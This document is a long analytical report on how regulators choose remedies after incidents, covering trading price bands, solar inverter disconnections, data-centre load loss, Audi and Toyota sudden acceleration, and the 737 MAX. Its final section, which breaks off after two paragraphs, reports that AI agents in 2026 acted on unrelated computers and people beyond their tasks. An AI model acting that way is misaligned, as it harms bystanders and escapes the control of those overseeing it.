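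A single mistyped order could execute at an erroneous price and trigger a pause (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*, 2012). The exchanges therefore proposed replacing the pauses with "limit up, limit down", which prevents trades at such prices.

Under the plan, exchanges calculate a reference price, the average over the previous five minutes, and allow trades only within a band around it. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* gives the band as 5% either way for heavily traded shares and 10% for most others. If a heavily traded share has averaged $40, it can trade only between $38 and $42. An investor's order to sell at any price waits if no one is offering $38 or more, even if someone has offered to buy at one cent.

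The band moves with the average price. If the shares trade near the bottom of the band and the average falls to $38.50, the new limits are about $36.58 and $40.43. A company with bad news can therefore still lose much of its value in a day, but not in three minutes. If trading within the band is impossible for more than 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading for five minutes, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. The pause gives people time to decide whether the fall is real. The limits are twice as wide around the opening and close, when prices normally move more.

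A second set of limits, which the SEC approved alongside the bands, covers the entire share market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m., all trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The flash crash would have crossed the first threshold, because the main indices were down more than 7% at their lowest point that afternoon. Falls of 7% stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

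The bands took much longer to introduce than the first pauses. According to Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers*, the SEC approved them on 31 May 2012 and planned to start them in February 2013. They began in April 2013, almost three years after the crash, and remained a pilot for six years, until the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made them permanent.

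In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, SEC economists Hughes, Ritter and Zhang counted large price moves that quickly reversed, as in a small flash crash. These were less frequent under the bands than before individual shares had any limits. They also found some evidence that the bands worked better than the first pauses. Because this is a before-and-after comparison and markets also differed in other ways between the periods, the bands may account for only part of the decrease.

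The bands also caused problems. On the morning of 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower, the exchanges paused trading more than 1,200 times, mostly in funds that trade like shares. Dealers could not tell what the funds were worth because many of the underlying shares were not trading normally. SEC staff examined that morning in *Equity Market Volatility*. One weakness was how the exchanges set the reference price at the start of the day for securities that had not traded in the opening auction. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* found that trading pauses fell by more than 75% after the exchanges corrected this, so many of the earlier pauses had evidently protected nobody.

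Berman acknowledged in 2010 that a price band "treats only the symptom". The bands don't stop a fund from using a volume rule with no price limit, or make dealers stay in a falling market. Kirilenko and colleagues nevertheless preferred short pauses to taxes or restrictions on high-frequency traders, who would pass the cost on to everyone else. Their case rests partly on the five-second stop in the E-mini, after which the price recovered. Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the stop caused the recovery. They noticed that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed during the crash, and that the recovery began just after the data feed started to label these reports as late. Perhaps traders came back because they could trust the data again. If so, better data would help as well as pauses, but this is a preliminary idea from a draft paper.

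### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire burned under high-voltage power lines in southern California. Smoke and heat can make electricity jump between lines, and at 11:45 a.m. two conductors of a 500 kV line short-circuited. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should have. But solar plants across the region cut their output by 1,178 MW, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. They did so in response to what their own equipment measured; the fault had not disconnected any of them.

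The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, investigated with the regional body for the western states. NERC's presentation *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) shows that the plants came from 26 solar developments and used inverters from ten manufacturers, so a single faulty product could not explain the loss. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) gives three reasons for the loss, in round figures.

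About 700 MW disconnected because inverters measured a grid frequency below 57 Hz. The normal frequency is 60 Hz, and the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. A short circuit makes the voltage wave jump, and an inverter that calculates frequency from a very short stretch of the wave can register the jump as a drop in frequency. A backward jump of 11 degrees is about 0.03 of a cycle. Measured over 10 milliseconds, it looks like a drop of 3 Hz, from 60 to 57, but over five seconds it looks like a drop of only 0.006 Hz. The inverters waited just 10 milliseconds before disconnecting, and then stayed off for about five minutes.

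About 450 MW more was lost when inverters stopped feeding in current because the voltage had dropped more than 10% below normal. These inverters stayed connected, and their output returned over about two minutes. The last 100 MW was lost when inverters disconnected because of excess internal current. The manufacturers had not yet found the cause, which may in some cases have been a malfunction.

The plants' owners had understandable reasons for their settings. NERC's standard at the time had a table that listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or below in the western grid. This meant that plants were allowed to disconnect at those frequencies, but manufacturers had read it as a requirement. Some connection agreements in California also said that solar plants "may cease to inject current" during a fault. And the electrical code required inverters to pass a safety test based on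 a standard for small generators on local lines, which are supposed to disconnect quickly so that they don't keep an isolated line live while someone is working on it. An inverter could therefore pass its safety test and follow its connection agreement but still respond badly to a disturbance on the main grid.

During NERC's investigation, a manufacturer played the recorded fault back through its inverters and reproduced the misreading. It agreed with the grid operator that its inverters would wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency. The second kind of loss, in which inverters stop feeding in current at low voltage, was harder to prevent. At least one manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business. NERC asked only that inverters return to full output within five seconds if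 they were able to.

### Seven years of guidance

NERC followed its report with an alert recommending new inverter settings, as ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW of Solar* describes. Owners had to respond to the alert but did not have to follow its advice. In *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-Related Solar Outages*, the law firm Morgan Lewis wrote at the time that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which can make NERC's standards binding, might consider acting too. FERC ordered a full set of standards six years later.

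Solar plants had done much the same thing in ten other disturbances by May 2017, all smaller than Blue Cut. The table lists the larger events for which NERC published investigations in the following years. Several others occurred in California in the summer of 2021.

| Date | Event | Solar output lost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Blue Cut fire, California | 1,178 MW |
| October 2017 | Canyon 2 fire, California | About 900 MW |
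| April 2018 | Angeles Forest, California | About 880 MW |
| May 2018 | Palmdale Roost, California | About 710 MW |
| July 2020 | San Fernando, California | About 1,000 MW |
| May 2021 | Odessa, Texas | About 1,100 MW |
| June 2022 | Odessa, Texas | About 1,700 MW |

Voluntary action helped, but the disturbances continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) found that no inverters disconnected because of a misread frequency in the October 2017 event, so the manufacturer's new delay had worked. But some inverters again stopped feeding in current at low voltage, and others disconnected because of very brief spikes of high voltage. The two events in NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) also followed ordinary line faults. A speaker on Western Power Pool's *Power Insights Podcast Episode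 2* introduced the later San Fernando event as "number five in our series".

The Odessa events showed that the problem extended beyond California. In May 2021 a fault at a gas-fired plant in West Texas led solar plants up to 200 miles away to cut their output, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022). Thirteen months later, another fault in the same area caused the loss of more solar power, some of it from plants that had been involved the first time. The plants reduced output for various reasons, so no single change to settings would have kept them all running.

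The best argument for a performance standard is that a rule about one setting does not prevent other settings from causing the same result. If the rule instead requires a plant to keep supplying current through a disturbance of a given size and length, the manufacturer has to find all the settings that matter, including ones the regulator has never heard of.

In October 2023 FERC issued Order 901, which told NERC to write such standards for solar, wind and battery plants. NERC normally adopts standards by industry ballot, but drafts of the main one, PRC-029, failed, and NERC's board used a special power to get it adopted in 2024. FERC approved it in July 2025. PRC-029 requires plants to stay connected and keep exchanging current with the grid within stated ranges of voltage and frequency. Owners of existing plants can claim exemptions for hardware that cannot comply, so some of the old problem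 will remain until that hardware wears out. All the standards under Order 901 are due to be in force by 2030, more than 13 years after Blue Cut.

It is too early to measure the effect of PRC-029. A fair test would compare how much output solar plants lose per fault before and after they comply, adjusted for how much generation was running nearby at the time. The number of large events could rise even if the standard works, because there are far more solar plants than in 2016.

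### When the customers disconnect

On 10 July 2024 a similar event occurred in northern Virginia, this time among the grid's customers. A surge protector on a 230 kV line failed, and equipment that automatically tried to restore the line caused a series of short voltage dips over little more than a minute. Some 60 data centres, which the utility had not disconnected, switched to their backup power supplies, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid.

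The failed surge protector was a malfunction, but it doesn't explain the loss of demand. Data centres protect their computers with batteries that take over when the voltage dips. Many systems also count the dips, and if there are three within a minute, they move the building to backup power and leave it there until someone switches it back by hand. This rule is sensible for one data centre, because repeated dips may mean worse is coming. But because so many data centres in the area used a similar rule, they all disconnected from the grid at the same time.

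A sudden loss of demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage, just as a loss of generation lowers the frequency. Operators kept the grid stable, but they had to disconnect equipment that was supporting the voltage and then wait for data centres to return over several hours. In its January 2025 review, NERC pointed out that operators plan for the loss of large power plants but had not usually planned for losing so much demand at once.

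The first responses have again been mostly guidance. NERC set up a task force on large loads in 2024 and issued an alert with recommendations in September 2025. Texas's SB 6, passed in 2025, sets conditions for connecting new customers of 75 MW or more and lets the grid operator have them cut off in an emergency. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider rules on connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission grid.

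The power to disconnect a data centre during a shortage is useful, but the Virginia data centres disconnected without being asked. To prevent that, regulators would need an equivalent of PRC-029 for demand, requiring large customers to stay connected through ordinary voltage dips and to reconnect in a controlled way. Owners will object that their computers can't tolerate the dips, which may be true of some equipment. A battery that powers the computers for a few seconds without taking the whole building off the grid for hours would meet much of the objection.

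### Matching the remedy to the incident

The three kinds of remedy have very different records on speed and evidence.

| Remedy | First response | Main rule fully in force | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard: terrain warnings after Cali | Voluntary fitting within a few years | Over 9 years | Far fewer such crashes, but several causes |
| System limit: price bands | Trading pauses in 5 weeks | Almost 3 years to start as a pilot | Fewer sudden reversals than before any limits |
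| Performance standard: solar plants | Alert within a year | More than 13 years, if on schedule | None yet for PRC-029; the voluntary frequency fix worked |

A safeguard suits incidents in which many causes lead to the same last step, that step is easy to detect, and there is time to act. Terrain warnings meet all three conditions. The warning must also rely on different information from the system it protects. An alarm that took the aircraft's position only from a wrongly programmed route would have been useless at Cali. Safeguards work less well when false alarms are common, because people learn to ignore the warnings, or when events move too quickly for a person to react. The five-second pause in E-mini trading was useful only because a computer imposed it.

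Limits on the whole system suit incidents in which many participants react to one another and no participant's conduct would be dangerous alone. The regulator needs something it can measure for the system as a whole, such as a price, and someone with the power to stop everything at once. It does not need to know the cause, so the SEC could approve pauses in June 2010 even though its investigators would not finish assembling their data until August. A limit also stops legitimate activity, and interrupting one part of a system can disrupt the rest, as happened with the funds in 2015. A 15-minute market pause is only a nuisance, but a grid operator cannot use this remedy so freely because shutting down the grid is itself the accident that everyone is trying to avoid.

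A performance standard is the better choice when the harm depends on how each of many machines responds to a disturbance that engineers can describe in advance. It treats competing manufacturers alike and lets them find their own solutions. It needs a test that outsiders can repeat and good recordings of what each machine did. If regulators can't describe the disturbance, the standard will cover only the kinds of events that have already happened.

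Regulators can combine the remedies, and often should. They could use price bands and also require selling programs to have a price limit, which would deal with the fund's order more directly. A separate 2010 SEC rule already requires brokers to check their customers' orders against preset limits. In the power grid, load shedding is a system-wide limit that backs up the standards for individual plants, although the Iberian blackout showed that it can fail when the problem is not the one it was designed for.

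### What waiting costs

How much harm a slow rule does depends on what happens before it takes effect. On the American grid, six of the seven large events in the table came after NERC had published its first report. Reserves covered the losses each time, so the visible damage was small. The risk was larger, because the amount of solar power grew every year while many plants kept their old settings. In simulations in 2017, NERC found that one badly placed fault could lower the voltage at 7,200 MW of solar plants, six times what was lost in the Blue Cut fire. If all of them had disconnected, which was very unlikely, the frequency would have fallen far enough to cut off customers automatically.

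Voluntary guidance tends to work better when whoever pays for a fix also benefits from it. An airline that loses an aircraft loses passengers, its reputation and a great deal of money, so large airlines had good reason to buy better terrain warnings early. A solar plant's owner pays for new inverters, but the benefit goes to everyone on the grid, and the owner loses only a few minutes' sales when the plant drops out. Even a responsible owner may do nothing if NERC's advice, the connection agreement and the safety test conflict. The change that owners did accept, a new delay in the software, cost little.

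It can be worth waiting before writing permanent rules. The first trading pauses were crude, and the SEC learned from about a dozen of them that mistyped orders were a problem before it approved the bands. The pilot then revealed the faulty opening price. Permanent rules written in June 2010 would have been wrong. But the share market had an imperfect limit in place while the better one was being prepared, whereas grid operators relied on advice for seven years. FERC could have required the five-second delay in 2017 and left the harder question of old hardware for later. The manufacturer had already agreed to the delay by then, and investigators could replay the fault to check it.

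## How a response comes to target the wrong cause, and how to test for it

A prompt, well-drafted response can still address something that did not cause the incident. After the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, many Americans suspected a bomb. In September a presidential commission recommended better bomb detection at airports, and Congress soon set aside about $144 million for screening equipment. The NTSB later traced the explosion to fuel vapour, but the FAA did not require less flammable fuel tanks until 2008. The screening equipment would not have prevented the explosion, though it may still have been worth buying, because a bomb had destroyed another American airliner in 1988.

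### Why responses miss the cause

Investigators tend to find what their method is designed to find. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who study how organisations manage safety, cite the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". Investigators' manuals reinforce this tendency because they tend to share a model of how accidents happen. If a manual has headings for people, technology, organisation and information, its users will usually find something to write under each.

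Organisations also don't always fix what investigators find. *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) draws on interviews with 22 accident investigators in Sweden. According to Hutchinson's summary, which has the same title, the investigators believed that their remedies followed from the causes they had found, but the interviews suggested that practical constraints shaped both the causes and the remedies. Many inquiries stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those that already had an available remedy. So few interviews can show that this happens, but not how often it leads to the wrong remedy.

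A regulator has a similar reason to prefer causes it can act on. NHTSA can order recalls but can't retrain drivers, so a finding about the car is more useful to it. The evidence for this tendency comes mostly from individual cases, and some of them contradict it. When NHTSA investigated Audi in the 1980s, it attributed most of the accidents to drivers' mistakes.

Public pressure encourages legislators to act quickly. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about a month after the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud. In a 2005 article, the legal scholar Roberta Romano reviewed research on several of the Act's main requirements and found little evidence that they would improve companies' accounts or performance. She argued that legislators in a hurry had adopted proposals that were already in circulation, and she later recommended that laws made in a crisis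 should expire unless legislators renew them. Another legal scholar, John Coffee, replied that a crisis is often the only time when reformers can overcome an industry's lobbyists, who would use the expiry date to undo the reform. Both arguments concern financial law, but they probably also apply in other fields, where a quick response is more likely to fit the problem poorly but waiting may mean that nothing is done.

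Blaming a person or an enemy can end an inquiry early. Stopping at the last person who acted reflects what the safety researcher Dekker (2017) calls the "old view" of human error. The chapter *Making Recommendations* in his field guide explains that remedies aimed at individuals disappoint because people told to be careful are careful only for a while, and when someone is dismissed, another person soon makes the same mistake. Blaming an enemy can also end an inquiry, because catching him seems to solve the problem. The cause of the TWA crash remained an open question partly because the safety board kept working while the FBI looked for a bomber.

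### Audi and the wrong pedal

In a typical case of sudden acceleration, a driver starts an automatic car and shifts out of Park. The car surges forwards or backwards at high power, the driver reports pressing the brake with no effect, and the car hits something. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), 107 owners of the Audi 5000 had complained of such accidents by early 1982. Audi said it could find nothing wrong with the cars but suggested that a floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal. It then began the first of five recalls. In 1983 it raised the surface of the brake pedal on older cars, after NHTSA's tests showed that drivers of these cars were unusually likely to press both pedals at once.

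The complaints continued, and in March 1986 owners and campaign groups held a press conference to demand a federal investigation. Sales fell sharply. Time magazine reported an alleged toll of more than 1,300 accidents, five deaths and 441 injuries. Many owners suspected an electronic fault.

NHTSA asked the federal Transportation Systems Center to review ten car models independently, with help from outside experts. In *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, Pollard and Sussman (1989) started from what such an accident requires. An engine produces high power only if its throttle, the valve that admits air, is wide open. In the cars of the time, only the driver's foot or the cruise control could open it that far. A stuck-open throttle would normally leave evidence, and so would failed brakes. They found no plausible way for brakes to fail completely and then recover. They concluded that when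 there was no sign of a stuck throttle or a cruise-control fault, the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or had pressed both.

Drivers can press the wrong pedal without realising it. In three experiments that Pollard and Sussman describe, researchers made a car's engine speed up unexpectedly while people were driving, and about four of the 331 drivers pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. That is a small proportion, but millions of people start their cars every day. A later study, *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles* (Tomerlin and Vernoy, 1990), recorded 26 pedal errors by drivers of stationary cars, 14 of them typical of unintended acceleration.

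The car also mattered. Pollard and Sussman measured the pedals of 17 vehicles. In all those with high complaint rates, a driver who pressed both pedals with one foot, using light to moderate force, could make the car move while feeling much as if they were pressing only the brake. Some Audis also had a faulty electronic idle control that could push the car forward for up to two seconds. The push was too weak to cause the accidents directly but strong enough to startle someone into hitting the wrong pedal. In medical device terms, most of these accidents were use errors, which the design made more likely and a malfunction sometimes triggered. The link with pedal design is less certain than the rest, because three earlier NHTSA studies found that pedal dimensions could not be used to predict which cars would have the problem.

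Audi's most effective remedy was the shift lock, which keeps the car in Park unless the driver is pressing the brake. Audi began fitting it to existing cars in August 1986. Wolfgang Reinhart of NHTSA compared accident dates with installation dates in a paper in the agency's *The Fourteenth International Technical Conference on Enhanced Safety of Vehicles* (1994), using a questionnaire that NHTSA had sent to about 100,000 owners. Cars without the lock had 2.8 times the accident rate of cars with it. Among all makes of the 1992 model year, owners reported 2.1 such accidents per 100,000 cars without shift locks and 0.5 per 100,000 with them.

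These results also test the diagnosis. A shift lock does not affect the engine or brakes, so it should have made little difference if hidden faults in them had caused the accidents. It should work best when the driver is shifting out of Park, and the reports fit this. Among 1991 and 1992 models, 70% of the accidents in cars without locks began during that shift, compared with 20% in cars with locks. The earlier recall for sticking accelerators had failed the same test, because the recalled Audis continued to produce an unusual number of reports until they got shift locks.

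The comparison has weaknesses. Drivers decide whether to report an accident, and Pollard and Sussman found that complaints about the Audi peaked when television programmes discussed it. Audi also repaired the idle control in 1987, although accidents had fallen before most of those repairs. Ronald Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, still rejects the pedal explanation and relies on drivers' reports that their brakes were ineffective. Anyone who agrees with him has to explain why a device reduced the accidents so much when it only makes drivers touch the brake first.

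### Toyota's mats, pedals and electronics

By the time Toyota faced similar complaints, part of the 1989 reasoning was out of date. Pollard and Sussman had ruled out engine computers because they knew of no car whose computer opened the throttle. From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry had an electronic throttle, which a computer opened in response to signals from the pedal. NHTSA still relied partly on the 1989 principles when it closed an investigation of this system in 2004. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, NHTSA also used criteria from the 1989 report to sort complaints and set aside those that looked like pedal errors. This saved investigators time, but it could have made an electronic fault harder to notice if its symptoms looked like a driver's mistake.

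The argument about brakes held up better. In tests described in NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), one steady press of the brake stopped or nearly stopped a Camry from 65 mph at full throttle. But pumping the brakes used up the vacuum that assists them. Holding a stationary car at full throttle then took up to 268 pounds of force on the pedal, more than a driver could reasonably apply.

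In 2007 NHTSA investigated a different kind of complaint, in which drivers had deliberately accelerated, usually on fast roads, and the car stayed at full power after they lifted their foot. A loose rubber floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, so Toyota recalled the mats and warned owners to secure them. On 28 August 2009 a Lexus on loan from a dealer crashed near San Diego at very high speed, killing four people. The dealer had fitted a mat meant for a larger model. Three days earlier, the pedal had become trapped while another customer was driving the same car, but that driver escaped.

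NHTSA concluded that recalling mats and educating drivers was not enough, and pressed Toyota to act on the pedals. The pedals worked as designed, but their shape and the way they met the floor made it easier for a mat to trap them. Toyota agreed to reshape or replace them in 3.8 million vehicles and later added another 1.1 million. A separate recall in January 2010 covered 2.3 million vehicles with accelerator pedals that could stick or return slowly, which was a malfunction. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted that it had misled the public about both problems. It had said the first recalls addressed the root cause, but they left out some models with a similar risk.

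Many people meanwhile suspected the electronics. Members of Congress were already considering new safety laws when Kirchhoff and Peterman briefed them in April 2010 (*Unintended Acceleration in Passenger Vehicles*). The proposals responded to hundreds of reported accidents and more than 50 deaths that might be linked to certain Toyotas. NHTSA had asked NASA for help only the month before.

### What NASA could and could not rule out

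NASA's engineers first worked out how the throttle system was designed and listed the ways it might open the throttle without the driver's input. They sorted these into nine areas, including the pedal, the throttle and the cruise control, according to the appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*. They then tested the likely weaknesses in laboratories and cars, and checked complaints and warranty records for signs of them. They also analysed the software and exposed six cars that drivers had complained about to strong electromagnetic interference.

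The engineers found no electronic cause of large throttle openings. Two pedal-sensor faults could in theory imitate a driver pressing the pedal, but only if they occurred in the right order and with electrical resistances in a narrow range. Faults outside that range would leave an error code, and NHTSA found no trend of such codes in the warranty records. The engineers did find a short circuit in one car's pedal, caused by a hair-like growth of metal called a tin whisker. In tests, this fault could make the throttle jumpy and sometimes stopped the computer from giving the brake priority, but releasing the accelerator always closed the throttle.

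People who used the study often left out its limits. Most of the analysis covered one version of the 2005 Camry, and the cars kept no record of the software's state before an incident, so the engineers could have missed a rare fault that had occurred. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) cautioned that the absence of proof did not vindicate the system. IEEE Spectrum quotes a less careful statement by the Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period."

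Critics focused on the gap between those two statements. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had long argued for the electronic theory, pointed out that NASA had found ways for the throttle to open without leaving an error code. Circuits Assembly reported that scientists at CALCE, an electronics reliability centre, thought it highly likely that tin whiskers could cause a failure that nobody could detect later. According to HuffPost, NASA found whiskers in all three pedals it inspected, but none of the pedals came from a car that had accelerated at high speed. NHTSA replied that it had already established that whiskers could not cause such incidents.

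The most serious challenge came in an Oklahoma courtroom in October 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped off a motorway exit in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a small memory corruption in the car's computer could stop a program that controlled both the throttle and several of its safeguards. In some conditions, he said, the car would then keep accelerating while the driver was pressing the brake. Barr also said NASA had assumed the computer's memory could correct such errors, when in this model it could not. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown a software fault in her car. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury considered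 punitive damages.

Barr's evidence makes it hard to deny that Toyota's software could have caused an accident. It is little help in estimating how many accidents the software did cause, and a civil jury has to decide only what was more likely than not in one crash. In 2010 NHTSA inspected cars from alleged incidents. Their data recorders indicated that, except in one case of a trapped pedal, the drivers had pressed the accelerator and braked late or not at all. A recorder that gets its pedal reading from the car's own electronics can't fully rule out a fault in them, but the recordings are still good evidence that most low-speed incidents were pedal errors. The National Academies later judged that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation, although they found it troubling that the agency had needed NASA to answer questions about electronics.

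NHTSA also considered a remedy that did not depend on settling the argument over the cause. A brake override cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals, and NASA described it as a broad defence against electronic, software and mechanical failures. It would have helped when a floor mat trapped the accelerator and with many electronic faults, but not when the driver's foot was only on the accelerator. An override that runs on the failing software could also fail. Toyota fitted it to the recalled models with keyless ignition, and the U.S. Department of Transportation announced in 2011 that NHTSA was considering a rule to require it in all passenger vehicles.

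### Relying on pilots after the first 737 MAX crash

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was giving false readings. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a flight-control function called MCAS used only one at a time and was using the faulty one. MCAS acted as if the nose was dangerously high and repeatedly pushed it down until the crew lost control. This was a mixed case because the sensor had malfunctioned, but MCAS responded to the false reading as its specification required.

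The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days after the crash. It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for recognising the problem and switching off the motor that moves the tail. The directive did not name MCAS. The FAA was treating the crew's response as the part of the system to strengthen, at least until Boeing had changed the software.

A flight the day before the crash offered some support for that choice. The same aircraft had the same problem, and its crew switched off the motor and landed safely, but they had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. An investigator could read this near miss as evidence that the procedure worked or that two pilots might need help to carry it out.

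In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal accidents over its life, or roughly one every two or three years. They assumed that about 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation. The number of accidents in such a model is proportional to the share of crews that fail, so if one crew in ten failed, the estimate would be ten times as high. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

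The FAA had reasons not to ground the aircraft. The fleet was still small, so the expected number of accidents in the few months before a software update was far below one, and grounding an aircraft type has large costs. But the estimate depended on an assumption about pilots that the first accident had already called into question.

Investigators still disagree about the causes of the Ethiopian crash. AirInsight quotes the Ethiopian report as finding that reliance on one sensor made MCAS vulnerable to unwanted activation. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but wanted the report to mention how the crew had managed the emergency, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. AIN (2023) reported that the NTSB also disputes the Ethiopian investigators' finding that an electrical problem made the sensor fail. The software changes that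 the FAA required in 2020 don't depend on which side is right. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Pilots also have to train for the problem in a simulator.

### Choosing a remedy when the cause is uncertain

A simple calculation can help a regulator choose a remedy before it knows the cause. Suppose robots that carry supplies around hospitals have begun to hit people, and the accidents cost $10 million a year. Investigators think there is one main cause but aren't sure whether staff are misreading a display, two control programs are giving conflicting commands, or the robots are misjudging wet floors.

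The regulator could require retraining, which would prevent 40% of the accidents if staff are misreading the display and none otherwise. It could instead require a speed limiter, which would slow the robots near people and prevent half of the accidents whatever the cause.

| Possible cause | Probability | Expected cut from retraining | Expected cut from speed limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread display | 0.5 | 20% | 25% |
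| Conflicting programs | 0.3 | 0 | 15% |
| Wet floors | 0.2 | 0 | 10% |
| Total | 1.0 | 20% | 50% |

Retraining addresses the likeliest cause, but the speed limiter prevents more harm. It prevents more even if the display is certainly to blame.

Costs can reverse the choice. If retraining costs $0.5 million a year and the limiter $2 million, retraining has a net benefit of $1.5 million and the limiter $3 million. The limiter would lose its advantage if it cost more than $3.5 million, or if it caused new accidents costing more than $1.5 million a year, perhaps because slow robots blocked a corridor during an emergency.

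A firmer diagnosis could also change which remedy is better. If the regulator can choose only one remedy and the limiter adds no new risk, retraining becomes the better choice once the probability that staff are misreading the display exceeds 87.5%. Under the same assumptions, knowing the cause for certain would improve the expected result by $0.25 million a year, because there is an even chance that it would lead the regulator to a remedy worth $0.5 million more. But delaying the limiter costs $0.25 million for each month of further investigation. A short inquiry could be worth the wait, but a long one should continue after the limiter is in place.

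If the regulator can afford both remedies, and their effects are independent, the expected cut in accidents is 60%. This is less than the sum of 20% and 50% because the two remedies would prevent some of the same accidents. The ten points that retraining adds are worth $1 million a year, so it would still repay its cost.

The probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation. Experts may give numbers that reflect their training, and the list may omit the true cause. A regulator can allow for this by adding "something else" to the list of causes and asking which remedies would still work in that case. General safeguards usually would, so there is good reason to prefer them early on. But a safeguard that works in every imagined case may be hard to build, while retraining can start within a week.

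### Tests before and after adopting a rule

Before adopting a rule, a regulator can check whether it would have prevented the incident. It should also check the rule against near misses, because a rule written around one event may fit only details peculiar to that event. Toyota's 2007 mat recall would have failed this test if the regulator had included cars fitted with the wrong mat, as in San Diego. The shift lock passes the test for accidents that begin in Park, but not for those that begin with the car already in gear.

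The regulator can then assume that its main diagnosis is wrong and ask what the rule would still achieve. Limits on share prices are useful whichever account of the flash crash is right, and the revised MCAS tolerates a false reading whether a bird or a wiring fault caused it. A narrow remedy can still be right when the evidence is strong. The test is most useful when officials are confident because a person or an enemy is easy to blame.

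The new risks a fix creates are easy to miss because they are often another team's responsibility or appear years later. Pollard and Sussman warned that moving a car's pedals further apart might slow emergency braking, and would not recommend the change until researchers had measured this. In a simulator study that Reinhart cites, drivers made the most pedal errors with the layout of a car whose pedals differed greatly in height, even though that car had fewer sudden accelerations than average. The drivers were catching their feet under the brake pedal. After the September 2001 attacks, regulators required stronger locks on cockpit doors. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a lock to keep his captain out, then deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing 150 people.

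A rule also needs a review date, and the regulator should decide in advance what result would make it change its approach. Counting accidents before and after the rule is rarely enough. Regulators tend to act when reports are unusually numerous, so the count may fall afterwards even if the rule does nothing. Publicity can also raise or lower the count. Comparisons between similar products with and without the remedy are more convincing, as with the shift lock. When accidents are few, direct tests can help, as in NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot update.

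When accidents are rare, a first year without one is weak evidence that a remedy works. If a hazard causes one crash every two years on average, the chance of a year without any is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, even if the remedy is useless. Reviewers could instead count more frequent warning signs, such as false sensor readings that activate a safeguard, and check whether the system handled each one as intended under the rule.

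A rule that once worked may also need review because conditions have changed. In a paper filed with NHTSA, the engineer Costas Lakafossis credits safety interlocks with making sudden acceleration rare, but argues that powerful, quiet electric cars have brought a new wave of cases. His explanation is plausible, because Pollard and Sussman suggested that engine noise helps drivers notice they are on the wrong pedal, and that a powerful engine gives them less time to correct it. To test his explanation, NHTSA could compare accidents per mile in electric and petrol cars with the same type of shift lock, and record whether each accident began as the driver shifted out of Park.

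## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were classified

Between April and August 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly acted on computers and people that had nothing to do with their tasks, though nobody had told them to. Developers, victims and regulators have variously described these events as a fault of the model, a badly prepared test, an attack, or a failure by the company that ran the agents, and each description implies a different remedy.

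### The main events

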